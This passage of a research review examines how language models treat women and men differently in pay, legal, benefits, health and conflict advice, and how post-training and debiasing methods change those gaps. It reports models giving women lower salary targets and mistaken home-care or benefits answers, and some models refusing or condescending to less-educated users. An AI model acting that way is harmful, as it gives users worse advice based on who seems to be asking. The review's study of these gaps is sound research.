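- **Compassionate:** the instructions told the model to be warm and caring, use hedges such as "I think", and acknowledge that a sentence can have several meanings.

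The participants included 53 men and 49 women. Nova analysed the answers of the six non-binary participants separately because the group was so small.

Participants rated the condescending chatbot as more patronizing and less respectful than either of the others, and they enjoyed using it less than the compassionate one. This was broadly true of both women and men. In the written comments, some people of each gender complained that it was rude or arrogant, and others praised it. One woman wrote that she liked its simple explanations, while another felt she had "been mansplained to".

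Women reported less pleasure than men after talking to the chatbots, averaging 47.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 60.2 for men (an effect size of about 0.55, calculated from the test statistic). These averages cover all three chatbots, and the gap didn't differ significantly from one chatbot to another, so the result doesn't show that condescension bothered women more. Women may also have been less happy to begin with, since Nova measured pleasure only after the conversation.

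Two results suggest that women and men perceived the chatbots differently. Women felt more strongly than men that the chatbot believed it knew more than they did, especially when it was the condescending one, and they rated the default chatbot as more confident. However, these are two of 38 ratings, about as many as chance would produce, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. But each chatbot had only about 17 women and 17 men, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

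The experiment can't separate manner from substance, because the instructions changed both. When one participant entered "call me a taxi", the condescending chatbot explained at length that a taxi can take someone to new places, but never mentioned that the sentence could also be a request to be addressed as "a taxi". Nova had told it to leave out context and other perspectives, while telling the compassionate chatbot to include them. When a sentence is ambiguous, the other meaning is an important part of a substantive explanation. The compassionate chatbot's instructions called for more substance as well as more warmth, and people may have liked that chatbot for either reason.

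*Mind the Style* (2026) compared friendly and direct chatbots, measuring whether people completed a task and how satisfied they were. The effect of the chatbot's style didn't differ significantly between women and men on either measure. The friendly style seemed to help women somewhat more, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis for future studies. They warn against automatically giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one.

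## Caution and ambition in advice on health, money and work

On health, money and work, a model may recommend different things to women and men, such as asking for a lower salary or treating a symptom at home. Recommendations and explanations can differ independently. Suppose a model recommends that a man ask for $150,000 and a woman ask for $144,000, and gives both the same reasons, based on what similar jobs pay. Her advice is worse, but her explanation is as substantive as his. Or suppose it recommends that both see a doctor about a headache, but lists the symptoms that would make it an emergency only for the man. Her explanation is then thinner, although the recommendation is the same.

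Researchers have mostly compared recommendations, since a salary or a "yes" is much easier to compare than a paragraph of reasons. The models they tested usually set lower salary targets for women. On law, benefits and health, the direction of the gender difference depended on the model and the question. When users described their own bad behaviour, models judged men more harshly than women.

### Pay negotiations

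Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, analysed 86,000 responses in two audits of advice on job negotiations. In the first audit, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on professionals' requests to an AI negotiation coach. Each request identified the user as a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, working as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average.

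The second audit was larger and more tightly controlled, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each query described a job candidate, using a first name and matching pronouns to indicate gender. The model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 things the candidate could negotiate.

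All four models set higher targets for men, by $5,820 on average. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. Each model answered the same number of queries, so the average without Claude would be about $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the shared direction than on the average. The effect sizes ranged from 0.14 to 0.56, so a randomly chosen target for a man would be higher than one for a woman about 54 to 65 percent of the time. A woman given one of these targets could not know that it was low.

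The models also gave men wider negotiating ranges. Claude's were $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as giving men more flexibility. Part of the difference may come from the higher targets, because a range of 15 percent either side of a larger salary covers more dollars.

In the first audit, the candidate is the user, who states their own gender. In the second, the pronouns suggest that the request described someone else, since people rarely call themselves "she". A model could have read such a request as coming from a friend, a coach or a recruiter. The second audit is therefore strong evidence that models advise differently about women and men, but only indirect evidence that they treat female and male users differently. The first audit's smaller gap of $2,408 is the better guide to how a model treats a user who says she is a woman.

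An earlier study of five models also found evidence of a gap in the advice users themselves receive. The researchers gave the models user profiles identical except for gender and asked what salary to aim for (The Next Web, 2025). FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) reports that the suggestions were lower for women, and quotes the researchers' finding that estimates such as salaries showed much more bias than tests of subject knowledge. A model could therefore treat women and men alike on a physics question and still advise them differently about pay.

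### What women and men should negotiate for

The rankings in the second audit also differed by gender. The table gives odds ratios for some of the 25 terms. A ratio above 1 means that models ranked the term higher for women, and one below 1 that they ranked it higher for men.

| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
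| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

If half of the lists for men put a term in the top ten, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that about 70 percent of the lists for women would too, while a ratio of 0.61 means that about 38 percent would. Models ranked 10 of the 25 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

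To test whether the pattern followed traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10, for one strongly associated with a breadwinner, to +10, for one strongly associated with a caregiver. They also calculated how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. Then they compared the order of the terms on the two measures, using Spearman's correlation:

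$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a term's positions in the two orders, and $n$ is the number of terms, 25. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.71, so the more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to emphasize it for men relative to women. The 95 percent confidence interval, −0.86 to −0.45, is wide because the calculation uses only 25 terms, regardless of the number of responses for each term.

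The correlation describes the pattern of the differences between women and men, not their size. If every gap were a tenth as large, the terms would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. The correlation also doesn't show that the models reasoned about breadwinners and caregivers, because they could instead have learned that texts about women's careers mention parental leave more often.

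If women care more about flexibility on average, that might justify a model ranking remote work higher for them, but it is a weak reason to recommend a lower salary for the same job. Born and colleagues argue that applying an average to a woman who has said nothing about her own preferences is still statistical discrimination. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, and cite research in which the difference between women and men shrank when the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

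An answer can list different priorities without being less substantive. Born and colleagues distinguish their finding from giving women less information or worse advice. In the open-ended audit, advice to women and men usually covered the same standard benefits, such as health insurance and retirement plans, and differed mainly in less common terms. Advice to women contained 80 percent of all mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 61 percent of all mentions of equity. These shares don't show how common each term was, so a high percentage could reflect a rare suggestion.

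An omission can still matter because a user who doesn't know that employees can negotiate for company shares can't ask a follow-up question about them. An answer that leaves shares out is therefore less complete for her, even if it discusses childcare at length. The ranking task couldn't measure omissions because the models only had to order the same 25 terms each time.

Born and colleagues also didn't test whether people follow the advice or what employers then pay, though they cite evidence that expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome. If a woman started on $5,820 less than a man and both received raises of 3 percent a year, the difference would add up to about $67,000 over ten years.

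### Salary, law and benefits after a real conversation

A different cue can reverse the salary gap. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal added their advice questions to real conversations from 1,396 people whose gender they knew. They tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. All the questions were in the first person, so the advice was for the user.

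Llama recommended slightly higher starting salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference for any gender or ethnic group in the main comparison was just over $400. In the audit by Born and colleagues, a later Llama model of the same size recommended $1,594 less for candidates with women's names. The jobs and wording also differed, but a reversal is unsurprising because different cues often produced gaps in opposite directions in the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues.

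On legal questions, Llama was more likely to give women the answer that favoured them. If a user asked whether she could refuse to let her employer track her phone, "yes" counted as favourable. But favourable answers aren't necessarily better, because the measure didn't account for whether they were correct. A woman who is wrongly told she has a right to refuse could lose her job by relying on that answer.

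Llama and Qwen were both less likely to tell women that they qualified for American government benefits, even though each question gave the details needed to decide and gender was irrelevant. The average shift was small, roughly 0.05 or less in log odds, which would lower a 50 percent chance of a "yes" to about 49 percent. Still, a wrong "no" could stop a woman from applying for money she is entitled to.

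The clearest gender result on health was that Qwen advised non-binary users to seek care significantly less often than it advised men to. The researchers describe no comparable tendency for women. Answers to individual questions often differed between women and men, but not in a consistent direction.

The choice of questions may make models look more sensitive than they usually are. For health and law, the researchers started with a larger set and kept the versions on which each model was most uncertain. A small influence can change an uncertain answer but is unlikely to change a clear one, such as most models' advice to go to hospital with severe chest pain. The models also had to reply with "yes", "no" or a number, so the results can't show whether women got fewer reasons.

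### Whether to see a doctor

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT tested health advice more closely in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They used patient messages, which were either questions about cancer or posts from a Reddit forum where doctors give advice. They excluded conditions that affect only one sex, which left 208 cases. They changed each message in nine ways that shouldn't affect the advice, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding hedges or inserting extra spaces.

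Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. The smaller Llama then converted every answer into a yes or no on three points, including whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The table gives the results for that point in percentage points, after the researchers subtracted the changes seen when they sent the original message again. "Wrongly" means that doctors had recommended more care.

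| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Swapping the patient's gender moved advice towards home care about as much as removing the capital letters did. In a separate test of diagnosis from written case descriptions, each change lowered accuracy by 7.7 percent. The models were evidently fragile, but these averages don't show that gender had a distinct effect. They also combine man-to-woman and woman-to-man swaps, so they can't show which group got more cautious advice.

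Gourabathina and colleagues compared messages from women with messages from men. After most of the changes to the messages, models were more likely to stop telling women to visit a clinic than men, including when doctors thought they should go. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men overall, but more of the changes for women were mistaken switches to home care.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports about 7 percent more errors for women. The paper gives that figure as an example from the messages with extra spaces, not as an average across all the tests. The article also reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the paper uses that range for changes in either direction. Changes towards home care rose by about 4.6 points on average.

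Even the direction is less certain than it looks, because the women and men in these messages wrote about different problems, and excluding ovarian and prostate cancer doesn't make the remaining cases equivalent. If more of the women's cases were borderline, small changes to the text would alter the advice to women more often. Reporting swaps to "woman" and swaps to "man" separately would avoid this difficulty, since each patient's symptoms would stay the same.

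The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to infer the patient's gender. The gaps by inferred gender were similar to the gaps by actual gender. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the model's perception of gender is key to understanding its biases. But a symptom or a turn of phrase might lead a model to infer that the patient is a woman and also affect its advice directly.

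A colourful writing style, with exclamations and words like "really", caused the largest shift towards home care. Studies cited in the paper associate both colourful and uncertain language with women writers, so women might get home-care advice more often. Uncertain language often changed the advice, but shifted it towards home care less than lower-case text did.

In a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students and four models answer the same questions about 800 case texts. This time the models had to answer yes or no directly, and they almost never recommended managing at home. The students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. The models were much more cautious than the students in this format, so they weren't generally too quick to recommend managing at home.

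The follow-up also reports that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. It measures consistency by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the changed text. These scores are hard to compare when one side nearly always gives the same answer. A model that answered "no" every time would be perfectly consistent but would score zero. A model that answers "yes" in 2 percent of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, while a student who answers "yes" in 40 percent can score up to 0.97. Some of the difference between models and students could therefore come from the measure.

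Neither study evaluated the explanations. In the first, the models wrote full answers, but the analysis kept only the yes or no. It would therefore count an answer that only advised a woman to stay at home the same as one that also told her which symptoms to watch for.

### Refusals and condescension

Evidence that models withhold knowledge from some users is clearer, but it mainly concerns education and language rather than gender. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now old models, on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. It put a short biography before the questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

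Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 percent of questions that came without a user biography. The other two models refused less than 2 percent of questions from the same users. When the researchers read the refusals, they classed 43.7 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users as condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users.

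Some of these responses withheld an explanation entirely. A user called Alexei, described as a villager who liked fishing and old cars, asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude replied that the question was unrelated to the interests he had mentioned and suggested another subject, although it had answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few real users introduce themselves in deliberately broken English. But the example shows that a model can withhold a correct answer because of who seems to be asking.

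These figures aren't evidence about women, but the paper includes a smaller comparison by gender, using biographies that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, Claude answered 79.5 percent of the questions about misconceptions correctly for men and 77.4 percent for women, a difference that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report was statistically significant. Among less educated users, Claude was significantly less accurate for women on both sets of questions. The researchers report no such result for GPT-4 or Llama.

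A gap of two percentage points is much smaller than the effects of education and language. It is also based on only a few names. Since the questions were multiple choice, a lower score means more wrong answers or refusals, not shorter explanations.

### Advice to users who behaved badly

In personal conflicts, models tend to be gentler with women. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 situations in which the user describes their own misconduct and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user tells their beekeeping partner that the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar was spent on a stand instead. Each situation has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

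Across ten models, answers about conflicts with a romantic partner put full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90.2 percent of men and 67.9 percent of women. Answers to men also contained 3.3 more punitive words on average, and answers to women contained 1.3 more sympathetic or mitigating words. In other conflicts, such as one over taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame was about 6 points.

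In *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, Popular AI (2026) points out a complication with the larger gap for couples. When the user changed from a man to a woman, the partner changed from a woman to a man, so the models might have been harsher towards men who misbehave, more protective of women who are wronged, or both.

Popular AI describes a study from October 2026 that separated the effects of each person's gender, using 11,270 disputes from Reddit and four models. Depending on the model, the odds of blaming the person being judged fell by 9 to 52 percent if that person was a woman, and rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2 if the other person was. Protectiveness towards the other person therefore seems to have had the larger effect. In GAMA-Bench's conflicts outside relationships, the other person's gender was unstated, so the 6-point gap is a better estimate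 of how the user's own gender affects the answer.

Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, but the results don't seem to depend on the choice of model. When Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 instead, 97.5 percent of the comparisons showed a difference in the same direction. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender, and the scores matched their majority view in 76 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the measure.

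The gentler answers to women may be an advantage, or they may withhold useful feedback. In conflicts with a partner, the share of the answer that instructed or accused the user was 14 percentage points higher for men, but this measure combines useful correction with lecturing. The count of sympathetic words also includes wording that puts the behaviour in context, which might help a user understand why she acted as she did. A woman could therefore have received less criticism and more explanation, or only more comfort.

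A substantive answer to the beekeeper would explain that the colony may starve without the sugar and that the partner should have had a say in how to spend the money. GAMA-Bench measured how harsh or sympathetic the answers were, not whether they made either point.

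## How post-training and other remedies change these differences

Nearly all the models in these experiments had already gone through post-training, so the gaps either persisted through it or came from it. OpenAI found much less gender stereotyping after reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model using scores given to its answers. Researchers at Meta found that the same stage made answers differ more by gender and race. Neither group measured whether explanations became more or less substantive for women.

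### Examples and ratings

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples explain less to women, the model can learn to do the same. Examples that give no sign of who asked could reduce the difference, because they teach the model to answer without relying on cues such as a name.

Counting gendered words in fine-tuning examples doesn't reliably predict how fine-tuning will change a model's portrayal of gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developer publishes its training data. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't specify the worker's gender, the odds that the story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised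 fine-tuning as before it. Yet the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and they mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

The prompts may explain part of that change. The earliest version couldn't follow instructions, so it had to continue a first-person description, while the later versions received a request. Two further stages of training raised the odds ratio to 2.77 and then 3.14, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that only the first increase is clear.

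When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. Stories about men became 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content than the earliest version's, depending on the stage. Stories about women, which had started out slightly more varied, gained 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and showed no detectable gain after the later stages. A similar effect on explanations would give women more uniform answers, but results from stories about fictional workers may not carry over to answers given to users.

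After supervised fine-tuning, people or other models usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on their choices. Raters could widen a gap by preferring warm, simple answers when a request seems to come from a woman, or narrow it by marking down any answer that leaves out the mechanism. But they would have to notice the omission, and Fox and colleagues showed that model judges often don't.

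The reward model can also react to gender itself. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers attach statements of race or gender to otherwise identical answers. Demir and colleagues report that reward models change their preferences when a statement such as "I am a woman" comes before the answer.

Writing style might also matter in post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that the public datasets behind many reward models contain very little African American Language, so those models train on few examples of it. Hedges and tag questions are part of most people's English, but they may also be scarce in such data. Van Koevering and Field found hedges in about 5 percent of the full sentences they checked in real chatbot requests, and tag questions in less than 1 percent.

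### OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues used their name-based test to compare four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning. Net rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. Based on a line fitted across models and tasks, the rate after reinforcement learning was 0.21 times the rate before it (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.24). The chart's caption seems to swap the axes, which would imply an increase, but the text clearly describes a decrease.

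The comparison covered a random sample of all requests and 18 tasks, including solving maths problems, identifying medical symptoms and debugging code. The researchers chose these tasks partly because they showed bias, so the reduction may differ in the other 48. The earlier versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't cover the effect of that stage. Eloundou and colleagues also note that other measures taken after supervised fine-tuning may have contributed to the reduction.

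Some of the improvement may come from better answers in general. For instance, GPT-4o-mini treated "44:4" as a division for both Melissa and Anthony, which left no reason to mention infants or chromosomes.

Eloundou and colleagues compared only stereotypes before and after reinforcement learning. The finished GPT-4o-mini used slightly simpler language with women's names, but they give no earlier figure, so reinforcement learning could have either reduced that difference or created it. Their test also couldn't detect a reaction to writing style, because both requests in each pair had the same wording. They acknowledge this and add that women and men may also write to chatbots about different topics.

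### How a reward changes a gap

A standard formula shows why a stereotype measure can fall so far while the model's association with gender stays as strong as before. Developers usually want high rewards without letting the model drift too far from its earlier behaviour, so they subtract a penalty for drifting, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. For a request $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the best trade-off is

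$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward. An answer that earns more becomes more likely, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the same difference in reward count for more.

Suppose a model gives a simplified answer to 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men who ask about the circuit, and the full answer to the rest. The odds of a simplified answer are 1.5 for women (60 to 40) and 1 for men, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Suppose also that the full answer receives $3\beta$ more reward regardless of who asks. Training then divides both odds by $e^3$, or about 20. The odds become 0.075 and 0.050, so 7 percent of women and 4.7 percent of men get the simplified answer.

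In a second case, raters still prefer full answers for everyone, but this preference is weaker for women by $0.5\beta$. This multiplies women's odds of getting a simple answer by another 1.65.

| | Women who get the simple answer | Men who get it | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Full answers earn 3β more for everyone | 7.0% | 4.7% | 2.2 points | 1.5 |
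| The same, but raters favour simple answers for women by 0.5β | 11.0% | 4.7% | 6.2 points | 2.5 |

In both cases far fewer women end up with the simple answer, which is a real benefit. But the model's tendency to treat women differently hasn't weakened in the first case and has grown in the second, even though the gap in percentage points is smaller than it was at the start. In general, if $a_w$ and $a_m$ are the extra rewards for a simple answer to a woman and to a man, then

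$$\log(\text{new odds ratio}) = \log(\text{old odds ratio}) + \frac{a_w - a_m}{\beta}.$$

So the odds ratio changes only if the reward depends on who asked. The gap in percentage points can grow or shrink even when the reward is the same for everyone. If 95 percent of women and 90 percent of men had initially received the simple answer, the same reward difference of $3\beta$ would have reduced those rates to 49 and 31 percent, widening the gap from 5 points to 18. If raters can't tell that the mechanism is missing from the simple answer, both answers earn the same reward and the rates stay at the original 60 and 50 percent.

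OpenAI's net stereotype rate changes in the same way as the gap in percentage points. In the first case, the share of pairs in which only the woman gets the simple answer falls from 30 to 6.6 percent, and the share in which only the man does falls from 20 to 4.4 percent. The net rate falls from 10 to 2.2 percent, a 4.5-fold drop that is well within the range OpenAI reported. The ratio between the two kinds of pair is still 1.5, the same as the odds ratio.

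The ratio of stereotyped to reversed pairs would be a better guide to whether training had weakened the association itself. In the finished GPT-4o-mini, that ratio was about ten to one. Eloundou and colleagues compare results before and after reinforcement learning using only net rates, so their comparison doesn't show whether the ratio rose or fell.

### A case in which training widened the differences

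Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested reinforcement learning on a model that showed few differences to begin with. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 requests and answers that never mentioned a person. Then they trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs of requests that should get the same answer but differed in gender or race. Skywork, a publicly available reward model, scored the answers.

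The model's answers became more helpful by Skywork's standard. But model judges gave them lower scores on all four measures of equal treatment: whether the core advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether its tone was consistent, and whether it avoided irrelevant remarks about the person's gender or race. The gap between groups also grew on a separate test of yes-or-no decisions.

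A likely reason is that the reward model tended to score the same answer higher when it was paired with the man's version of a request than with the woman's. The difference was 0.38 for answers the model had written for the man's version and 0.09 for answers it had written for the woman's.

The average of those figures, 0.24, is a flat bonus for requests that mention a man. It does not affect training, because the method compares an answer only with other answers to the same request. The remaining 0.15 in each direction is a bonus for fitting the answer to the gender in the request, which training does reinforce. This is the second case in the table, where the reward depends on who asked.

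Even a small bonus of this kind can matter when $\beta$ is small. Demir and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, after rescaling the rewards for each request to a standard deviation of about 1. A difference of 0.01 in the rescaled reward is then $10\beta$, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000 if training continued until the formula held exactly. Training stops long before that, but it still shifts the odds in the same direction.

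These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two experiments started with different models. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models showed clear stereotypes, while Meta's model treated groups almost alike and wasn't very helpful. Meta's requests also stated gender or race explicitly, often when describing someone other than the user, whereas OpenAI's gave only a name. OpenAI also trained much larger models with its own rewards and safeguards. The two studies show that the effect of reinforcement learning on these differences depends on what the model has already learned and which responses the reward model scores highly.

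Of the four measures, the most relevant to explanations is whether an answer assumes equal ability. Scores on this measure fell in the main experiment. They stayed near the top of the scale with every training method when the researchers used a more ordinary training mixture, which included requests with no demographic information and requests for which gender or race does matter. The judges' ratings were also noisy. On the pairs that should get equal treatment, agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, partly because most of the ratings were high.

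### Whether subtler associations survive

One common view is that post-training teaches models to hide prejudice rather than lose it. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks adapted from psychology to test models that pass standard bias tests. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a statistics blog post about an earlier version of the study, quotes a prompt with instructions to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a list that includes "home", "wedding" and "management". In the study, models tended to associate women with the home and men with the office, and these associations predicted the models' choices in related decisions.

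The study shows that a model can pass an explicit test and fail an implicit one. It is weaker evidence about what post-training does, because that result doesn't show how the same model behaved before post-training. The implicit test also makes the model choose a name for every word. A model might write "Julia" next to "wedding" because the word is stereotypically associated with women, and still explain a capacitor to Julia and Ben in the same way.

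*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares bias before and after post-training, but for race rather than gender. The share of Llama 3 70B's answers that showed explicit bias fell from 49.6 percent before post-training to 8.1 percent after. Implicit bias rose, with the post-trained model more likely to match the word "black" with guilt and weapons. But when the prompts used racial names instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained model gave biased answers only 38.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours, which did not trigger its caution about race. The words "woman" and "man" have no such second meaning, so implicit bias may not increase in the same way for gender.

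Other comparisons suggest that post-training has only partial effects. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues which found that post-training suppresses open stereotyping but leaves the underlying associations intact. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models and found that nearly all the pretrained models favoured the in-group when completing sentences such as "We are", while only some of the post-trained ones did. In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, post-training made women more common overall, but mechanics and carpenters were still the least likely to be women.

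Evidence about users fits the claim less well. Weeber and colleagues found that "I am a woman" changed the answers of seven post-trained models more than a woman's name did. If post-training had suppressed reactions to stated gender and spared subtler ones, the name should have had the larger effect. Training a model not to say that women are worse at mathematics may do little to stop it from using a stated gender when it gives advice. Writing style affects answers more than names do, which does look like a subtle reaction that post-training left in place, but nobody has shown that the model associates the style with women.

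Demir and colleagues provide better evidence for the narrower claim that standard tests can miss these differences. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their model looked less biased on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, but its free-form answers had become less equal on every measure. Multiple-choice tests therefore can't show that a model explains equally well to women and men.

Researchers could test how post-training affects explanations by asking each published stage of an open model such as OLMo 3 the same technical questions. They would vary the user's name and writing style separately and check the answers against a list of required steps. The later stages could all use the same prompts, though the earliest might need different ones.

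### Tests and instructions that developers use

OpenAI has made the test of names part of its standard evaluations and said in 2024 that it would use the results in decisions about releasing future models. It also published the hidden messages that pass a user's profile to ChatGPT, so that outside researchers can run similar tests. But a model could pass the test while leaving steps out of its explanations to women, as long as the omissions didn't look like harmful stereotypes. OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably affects fairness too.

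Demir and colleagues' judging rules come closer to the question. When gender matters to a request, an answer can score at most 1 out of 4 for tone if it gives women more reassurance, or men more technical detail, because of a stereotype. The rules are part of a research project, and the team plans to release the pairs of requests but not the rules.

One of the messages OpenAI published serves as a remedy because it tells the model when to disregard what it knows about the user. The model should first consider silently how closely the request relates to the user's profile, and acknowledge the profile only if the two are directly related. This message may partly explain why stereotypes were rarer with profiles than with saved memories. But a model could follow the instruction literally by never mentioning the user's name and still give her a simpler answer.

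Yan and colleagues tested a blunter instruction, which told models to ignore demographics, on conversations with two demographic cues, such as gender and age. They measured how far the instruction moved a model's film recommendations away from those associated with one of the cues. It helped a little in Qwen3 8B. In Mistral 7B, it had almost no effect on gender-stereotyped recommendations when the other cue was race, and it moved recommendations slightly towards the gender stereotype when the other cue was age. Ignoring gender altogether would also be wrong for questions where it is relevant, such as how much iron a person needs.

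Developers could instead withhold the name. This would reliably remove the effect of the name itself, but that effect is so small that most users would gain little. A user's topics, earlier messages and writing style would still reach the model. Withholding names would also prevent useful things, such as signing a letter. Eloundou and colleagues caution against simply aiming to ignore what users have stored, and point out that a chatbot that never responds would have no name bias. Developers could avoid most of the loss of usefulness by supplying the name only when a task needs it.

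### Rewriting requests

If a model reacts to hedges and tag questions, another program could remove them before the request reaches the model. Van Koevering and Field consider two versions. In the first, users run their requests through a rewriting tool. This takes extra computation, which they argue is in effect a charge for writing in a style more common among women. In the second, the company that runs the chatbot rewrites requests automatically or adjusts the replies afterwards. This spares users the effort but may override a style they chose deliberately.

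Their main experiment is in effect a partial test of rewriting. Direct versions of the requests got more complex replies, but the experiment doesn't show that those replies were more useful. Rewriting can also change what a person asked for, as when a request for an email became a request for guidance on writing one.

Rewriting a technical question can also hide what the user already knows. Suppose a student writes, "I think the current leads because of the capacitor, but maybe I've got that backwards?" Her wording shows that she has the right idea but doubts it, so a good answer would confirm the idea and explain why it holds. A program that shortened her message to "Explain why the current leads the voltage" would remove the best evidence of her understanding. A safer tool would leave the message unchanged and add an instruction to include every step the question needs, but none of these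 studies tested one.

### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it writes. Van Koevering and Field averaged a small Llama model's activations for hedged requests and for direct ones, and used the difference as a steering vector. They added this vector to the activations at the model's fifth layer, at strengths of −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30. Steering slightly towards the hedged style produced coherent text with more hedges, while steering strongly in either direction made the text incoherent. They conclude that the model's representation of style overlaps with features it needs to write coherently.

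This narrow range is one obstacle to using steering in a real chatbot. Another is that successful steering changed how tentative the output sounded, but the experiment didn't measure how complete it was. A useful remedy would have to make answers to hedged questions as complete as answers to direct ones.

Another approach is to remove a gender signal rather than add one. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that fits a linear probe for gender, deletes the direction the probe relied on, and repeats until the probe can no longer detect gender. This took 23 to 26 rounds and about 20 seconds, and it left the model's weights unchanged. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so gender information encoded nonlinearly could remain.

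In August 2026, Yan and colleagues tested removal on conversations with implicit cues. They averaged the change in activations that the gender cues had caused across many conversations, then removed that direction $v$ from each activation $h$ as the model wrote its recommendations:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component exactly. At $\alpha = 5$, the strength used in the main comparisons with instructions, it leaves −4 times the original component, so the method pushes the model in the opposite direction rather than making it neutral.

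At that strength, the intervention moved Qwen3 8B's recommendations away from the gender stereotype 2.5 to 2.8 times as far as the instruction to ignore demographics did. The most striking result for gender was in Mistral 7B. When conversations contained cues to both race and gender, the share of recommended films with a gender association fell by 17 percentage points, nearly one film in a list of five, while the share with a racial association hardly changed. In Llama 3 8B, removing the gender direction didn't reduce gender-associated films at all. The researchers report these shares at whichever strength worked best, so a developer who had to choose a strength in advance would probably do worse.

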